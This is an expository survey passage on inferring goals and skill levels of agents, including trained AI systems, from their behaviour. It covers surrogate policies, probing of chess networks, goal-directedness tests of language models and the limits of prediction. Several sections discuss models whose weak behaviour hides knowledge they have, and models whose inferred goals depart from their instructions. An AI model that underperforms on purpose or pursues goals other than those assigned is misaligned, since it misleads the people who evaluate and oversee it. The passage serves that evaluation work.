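Choosing a test takes much more computation than interpreting one. An exact score requires simulating data under every hypothesis about the agent, then checking how well every hypothesis explains each dataset. For four trees, six combinations of horizon and memory, and 20 datasets from each, Dubey and colleagues' calculation involves 480 datasets and 2,880 comparisons. With ten possible goals there would be 60 combinations, 4,800 datasets and 288,000 comparisons, so ten times as many hypotheses require a hundred times as many comparisons. A trained network can produce later scores with little computation, but Dubey and colleagues trained theirs on exact answers, which have to be calculated first.

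The observer can save work by simulating a random sample of the combinations, by dropping those that earlier behaviour has made very unlikely, or by extending partial plans only as the agent acts, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* shortens the list of goals by proposing ones based on the agent's progress. For example, if the agent has put the letter "n" on top of "g", "song" becomes a natural candidate.

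A shorter list of candidate goals is more likely to omit the true goal, and the fitted skill variable may then hide the omission. To reduce this risk, the observer should drop a goal only if it fits the behaviour poorly at every plausible skill level.

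## Adjusting surrogate policies to the skill of a trained AI agent

When the agent under study is a trained AI system, the observer can often train surrogates instead of relying on rare data. For example, an observer with enough computing power can train a chess network by rewarding it for losing, instead of collecting games by players who are trying to lose. This works for any candidate goal that the observer can write as a reward. Training is usually designed to produce the strongest possible policy, so the observer then has to weaken each policy to match the agent's skill.

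### Four ways to weaken a surrogate

| Method | What the observer does | Errors it produces | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added noise | Makes the policy choose partly at random | Scattered, and different on each attempt | Only the trained policy |
| Shorter search | Stops a planner early | Repeated wherever the best action pays off beyond the search | A planner and a model of the environment |
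| Earlier checkpoints | Uses copies of the network saved partway through training | Repeated in situations the network had not yet learned to handle | Training similar to the agent's |
| Skill input | Trains one network on agents of known skill, with their skill as an input | Those the recorded agents made | Recordings at many skill levels for every goal |

The choice of method can reverse the conclusion about the goal. Suppose a delivery robot makes ten runs past ten junctions. At nine junctions it always takes the route to the depot. At the tenth, it first turns towards a charger in eight of the ten runs. Its goal may be only to reach the depot, or also to visit the charger. Planning depth makes no difference to the second goal, because the charger is in plain view. At the tenth junction, however, the route to the depot looks like a dead end to a planner with a short search. Such a planner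 takes the wrong turning there 80% of the time and errs 1% of the time at the other junctions.

| Explanation | Log-likelihood of the 100 choices |
|---|---|
| Depot only, with fitted noise (8% errors) | −27.9 |
| Charger and depot, with fitted noise (2% errors) | −9.8 |
| Depot only, with a short search | −5.9 |

An observer who weakens the surrogates only with noise would favour the charger over the depot by about 70 million to 1. If the observer also includes the short-search surrogate, the odds favour the depot by about 50 to 1.

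The observer can choose a method by giving the agent a task with a known goal and seeing which kind of surrogate best predicts its errors. Shallow searches and early checkpoints were poor models of weak human chess players. An early checkpoint may better match a network that had similar training but less of it, although this is a guess until someone compares the two.

### What a rating setting changes inside a chess model

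A weak agent may lack the knowledge it needs, or have it and not use it. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, tested which is true of Maia-2, a single network that predicts human moves at different ratings. They kept the network's weights fixed and varied only the rating input. They studied more than a million positions in which Maia-2 predicted a serious mistake at the lowest rating but the best move from some higher rating upward.

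The researchers first trained *probes*, simple classifiers that predict a fact from the numbers inside a network. The probes covered 172 chess concepts, such as whether a particular piece is under threat. They averaged about 96% accuracy, and accuracy on each concept varied little between rating settings, with an average standard deviation of 0.57 percentage points. Probes trained at one rating also worked at the others. The concepts mattered to the choice of move, since in 93.6% of the positions the high-rating move dealt with at least one concept that the low-rating move did not.

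Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the output layer, which contains 8.2% of the network's parameters and turns its internal state into move predictions. They trained a separate copy for each of 71 concepts. In another experiment, they left the layer unchanged and amplified internal features associated with a concept. The table shows how often each version chose the best move.

| Rating setting | Original Maia-2 | Amplified features | Retrained output layer |
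|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

Amplifying random features raised accuracy in the lowest band to only 16.3%. Retraining the output layer only on internal states from the highest rating still raised lowest-band accuracy to 80.0%, so the low-rating states already contained most of what the layer needed. On positions involving other concepts, the retrained layers did worse than the original layer in every band except the lowest, so they had not simply become better at chess in general.

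Weak moves therefore did not show that Maia-2 lacked the relevant knowledge. However, the researchers chose positions in which the network already found the best move at high ratings, so weak play may be harder to correct in other positions. Their concepts also describe the current board rather than plans several moves long. A probe shows only that a simple classifier can extract the information from the network.

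Maia-2 also illustrates absorption. It was trained to predict human moves, so a blunder at a low rating is often a correct prediction. An observer who assumed that the network was trying to win would mistake this difference in goal for a lack of skill.

The unused knowledge does no harm when an observer uses Maia-2 only to predict weak players. It matters when the observer infers what an agent could do from its weak behaviour, because a small change to the agent or its instructions might produce much stronger behaviour. Jiao and colleagues caution that they have not shown that language models adapt their skill in the same way.

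*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) examines which parts of Maia-3 affect its move scores at each rating. The network has eight layers, each with 16 attention heads, which move information between squares of the board. At each of 19 ratings from 700 to 2500, Litman removed each head's output in turn and measured how much the network's score for a particular move changed. Litman then averaged the layer numbers, weighted by these changes, to get the typical depth of the computation behind the move.

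The main test used forks, moves that attack the king and queen at once, in positions where Maia-3 chose the fork at every rating. As the rating rose from 700 to 2500, the typical depth increased by 0.88 layers for knights and by 0.52 to 0.55 for pawns, bishops and rooks. For all four pieces, the depth rose with each increase in rating. One early head contributed about the same amount throughout, while two later heads became four to eight times as influential in knight forks. The network therefore reached the same move by partly different computations.

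Greater confidence alone does not explain the change, since the depth also increased for blunders, which became less likely as the rating rose. A deeper layer also does not correspond to looking more moves ahead, since the increase was similar for puzzles with checkmate in one, two and three moves. Raising Maia-3's rating input is therefore different from giving a planner a larger search budget, although Litman notes that human players plan further ahead as they gain expertise.

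The two studies are compatible, since a network could retain the same information at every rating while using different heads to act on it. But Litman did not test what Maia-3 represents at low ratings. An early checkpoint may be weak for a different reason, because it lacks information that a mature network keeps at a low rating setting. Litman describes an earlier study of the chess program AlphaZero, in which the network represented the advantage of having both bishops most clearly late in training.

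### Competence that varies by task

A rating summarises skill within one game, but a language model may do many unrelated tasks. Its skill can also vary within one task. In Arghal and colleagues' experiments, accuracy fell on larger and denser grids and with distance from the destination, but reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping its start and destination, made no significant difference. An observer could therefore try to predict the model's skill from a few measures of difficulty.

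Even a detailed measure of skill does not explain every choice. In another of Arghal and colleagues' tests, two equally short routes led to the destination, and one passed a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. Low skill would not make the model favour either route, so this result is better evidence that the key attracted it than a detour on a difficult grid would be. A habit of turning one way could have the same effect, so the researchers also ran a matching grid without the key.

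An observer can also keep the goal fixed and let the skill variable change. Merker and colleagues do this by using different values of β for a person before and after a robot asks the person to pay attention to a particular feature.

### Predicting performance from component skills

The two-block tower was one of four tasks that Everitt and colleagues used to compare language models' performance with their component skills. The tasks involved three to five blocks, each 5 to 10 cm tall.

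| Task | What the language model has to do | Skills measured separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Build the tallest possible tower from two blocks of unknown height | Estimating heights |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible | Listing arrangements, evaluating them, choosing the best |
| Plan and execute | Do the same, then build the towers despite distractions and random changes to its actions | The same three, and building a requested arrangement |
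| Combined | Do all of this with blocks of unknown height | All five |

The score, which they call *goal-directedness*, is the model's gain over random choice divided by the gain it would make if it fully used its measured skills. A score above 1 means that the researchers underestimated those skills.

Everitt and colleagues use simulation to estimate what full use of the skills would achieve. For the cognitive-effort task, they take the following steps:

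1. Draw a number of arrangements that the model might think of, based on how many it listed when that was its only task.
2. Add errors of the size it made when evaluating arrangements.
3. Pick the arrangement that then looks best.
4. Change the choice by as much as the model's choices typically missed the best arrangement.
5. Record the real height of the lower tower.

They repeat this 10,000 times and average the results. The simulation could also serve as a surrogate policy, because it shows how often an agent with these skills would build each tower. To test another goal, such as building the shortest tower, an observer could keep the measured errors and change only the rule in step 3. This works if the new goal draws on the same skills.

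Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in March and April 2025. Most did not make full use of their skills, especially when gathering information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Both scored very high on the plan-and-execute task, though no model did it perfectly, so their remaining mistakes there mostly reflected limited skill. By contrast, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a requested arrangement but no better than the other models at the whole task.

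Each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height, so taking too few could easily lead to the wrong tower. A model that measures a 9 cm block and an 8 cm block once each will rank them wrongly about 20% of the time. Averaging nine measurements of each block reduces this to 0.6%. If a model takes nine measurements per block when estimating height is its only task, frequent mistakes of this kind in the tower task can't come from an inability to measure.

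The researchers also checked whether models did worse simply because longer tasks involve more text. When they guided Gemini models through the components one at a time in a single conversation, the models generally did better than on the full task. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, while telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it performed well below the level predicted from its measured skills.

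The ranking of the models was similar across the four tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly general property of a model. But a low score has several possible causes. A model may fail to work out how the components fit together, although this seems to have been rare, judging by the researchers' logs. It may also be trading the assigned goal against another one. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained models to give short answers and finish quickly, which conflicts with taking many measurements.

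### Fitting goal and skill to language models

Few studies seem to have fitted goal and skill together to a trained AI agent whose goal the researchers already knew. Abels and colleagues did this with language models told to follow 24 sets of priorities in games, as did Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*. Both studies treated the instructions as the known goals, but a model may not have the goal it was instructed to pursue.

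Murthy and colleagues studied polite speech. In a typical question, someone has baked a cake, and the language model sees how many stars out of five the speaker would privately give it. The model then chooses what the speaker would say from eight options, such as "not amazing". The researchers assumed that it chooses each phrase with probability proportional to

exp(α × [w₁ × informativeness + w₂ × kindness + w₃ × impression])

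The last term measures how well the phrase conveys the balance of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project. The weights w represent the goal, and α corresponds to β. Murthy and colleagues inferred a joint posterior over all of these from a uniform prior.

The average α was 3.5 for Anthropic's models, 4.8 for OpenAI's and 6.2 for Google's. Instructions to be informative raised the weight on informativeness, as expected. Instructions to make the listener feel good lowered that weight, but they mainly raised the weight on the speaker's impression rather than on kindness, so the inferred goal only partly matched the instruction. On held-out data, the fitted parameters gave an average squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for a weak baseline of parameters drawn at random from a reasonable range.

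This is direct evidence that a goal inferred jointly with choice noise responds to instructions. It is weaker evidence about skill, because α measures consistency, and the task has no clear standard of competence. Murthy and colleagues also didn't compare their results with a version that fixed α at the wrong value. Such a comparison would show whether fitting α makes the inferred goal more accurate.

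In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied an agent with a clearer goal but did not fit its skill. GPT-OSS-20B had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a marked square on a 9 × 9 grid. The researchers used 3,194 of the model's moves to infer how much it valued each position, with a Boltzmann policy whose β was fixed at 1. Since the inferred values could take any size, fixing β mainly set their scale. The values predicted 45.2% of held-out moves that the model made after reasoning and 29.2% of those it made without reasoning, compared with 25% for random guessing.

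Okcu and colleagues also separated two sources of loss: choosing a poor action given where the agent appears to think it is, and uncertainty about its position. They estimated the agent's beliefs with probes, as Jiao and colleagues did for chess concepts. After reasoning, the loss from poor action choices fell from 0.467 to 0.268, while the loss from uncertainty rose from 0.214 to 0.314. The probes identified the agent's exact position 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after, even though its actions fitted its inferred beliefs and values better after reasoning.

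As in Maia-2, the information that probes could read from the network was a poor indicator of how good its actions were. But the sizes of the two losses are uncertain, because both depend on inferred values that predict fewer than half of the model's moves.

### Predicting unfamiliar agents and settings

A surrogate is most useful if it also works for agents that its designer has not studied. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated pedestrians. Each pedestrian had fixed preferences among 24 destinations and might wrongly believe that some were closed. The researchers trained a network on 2,040 journeys by 15 pedestrians, labelled with the pedestrians' true preferences, beliefs and destinations. The network then had to infer these from a new journey and earlier journeys by the same pedestrian.

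After seeing half of a journey, the network predicted the correct destination 36.3% of the time for familiar pedestrians and 36.1% for new ones. After the whole journey, the figures were 55.6% and 56.9%. Guessing would be correct about 4% of the time, so the method transferred well to people with new preferences. The experiment did not test transfer to new levels of skill, because every pedestrian followed nearly the shortest route with the same kind of noise.

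Halfway through familiar pedestrians' journeys, a Bayesian observer with a Boltzmann model of movement and a tuned β was about as accurate as the network, at 34.8%. By the end of the journeys, its accuracy had reached 93.1%. It had an advantage because it assumed almost the same kind of movement that the simulator used. An observer of a trained AI agent rarely has a model that matches the agent's behaviour so closely.

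An agent may also miss a goal because it holds a false belief. A pedestrian who walks past a favourite café may have lost interest in it or may wrongly think it is closed. Doering and colleagues' network was much worse at inferring beliefs than preferences, partly because false beliefs were rare in the training data. Removing its belief estimates changed its accuracy at identifying destinations by less than one percentage point.

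Even a fully skilled agent with accurate beliefs can be unpredictable in a new setting. Bellot and colleagues prove limits on what an observer can predict from an agent's behaviour and its results. They assume at first that the agent knows the effects of its actions in the original setting and maximises a reward that the observer can measure. Prediction is limited because several internal models of the world can fit everything the observer has seen and still lead to different actions after the world changes.

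Their example is a medical AI that chooses between an old and a new treatment. In the original setting, 40% of patients have good blood pressure. All of them do well with the new treatment, but only half do well with the old one. This gives the new treatment an advantage of 20 percentage points across all patients. A second drug now gives everyone good blood pressure. The other 60% had never had good blood pressure before, so the AI might believe that the new treatment would now help all of them and the old one none, or the reverse. It could therefore expect the new treatment's overall success rate to be anywhere from 40 percentage points lower to 80 points higher than the old one's, so the observer can't rule out either choice.

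More relevant experience narrows this range. With the same success rates, the observer could rule out the old treatment if more than two thirds of patients had good blood pressure in the original setting. Observing the AI in several settings also helps. But Bellot and colleagues prove that past behaviour can't rule out any decision if the observer knows only that something about the world will change, and not how.

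Limited skill and an uncertain goal widen the range further. The table shows the lowest possible advantage of each treatment, in percentage points, under different assumptions. The observer can rule out a treatment only if the other treatment's lowest possible advantage is above zero.

| Assumption about the AI | New treatment over old | Old treatment over new |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate beliefs and a known goal | −40 | −80 |
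| Beliefs slightly wrong about the original setting | −55 | −88 |
| A goal that usually agrees with the measured one | −64 | −82 |

In the second row, the AI's probabilities can differ from the true ones by a total variation distance of up to 0.1. In the third row, the AI pursues its own idea of health, which counts at least 90% of medically successful outcomes as successes. If nothing links the AI's goal to the measured goal, the limit falls to −100 for both treatments and the observer learns nothing.

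Bellot and colleagues treat imperfect choice as a separate case. An AI that notices only differences larger than some threshold λ may pick either treatment when the difference is smaller. To rule out one treatment, the observer must therefore show that the other's advantage is greater than λ. For example, if λ were 10 percentage points, a guaranteed advantage of 5 points would be enough to predict a perfectly rational AI's choice, but not this AI's. An observer who is unsure of the AI's goal, beliefs and threshold has to allow for uncertainty about all three at once.
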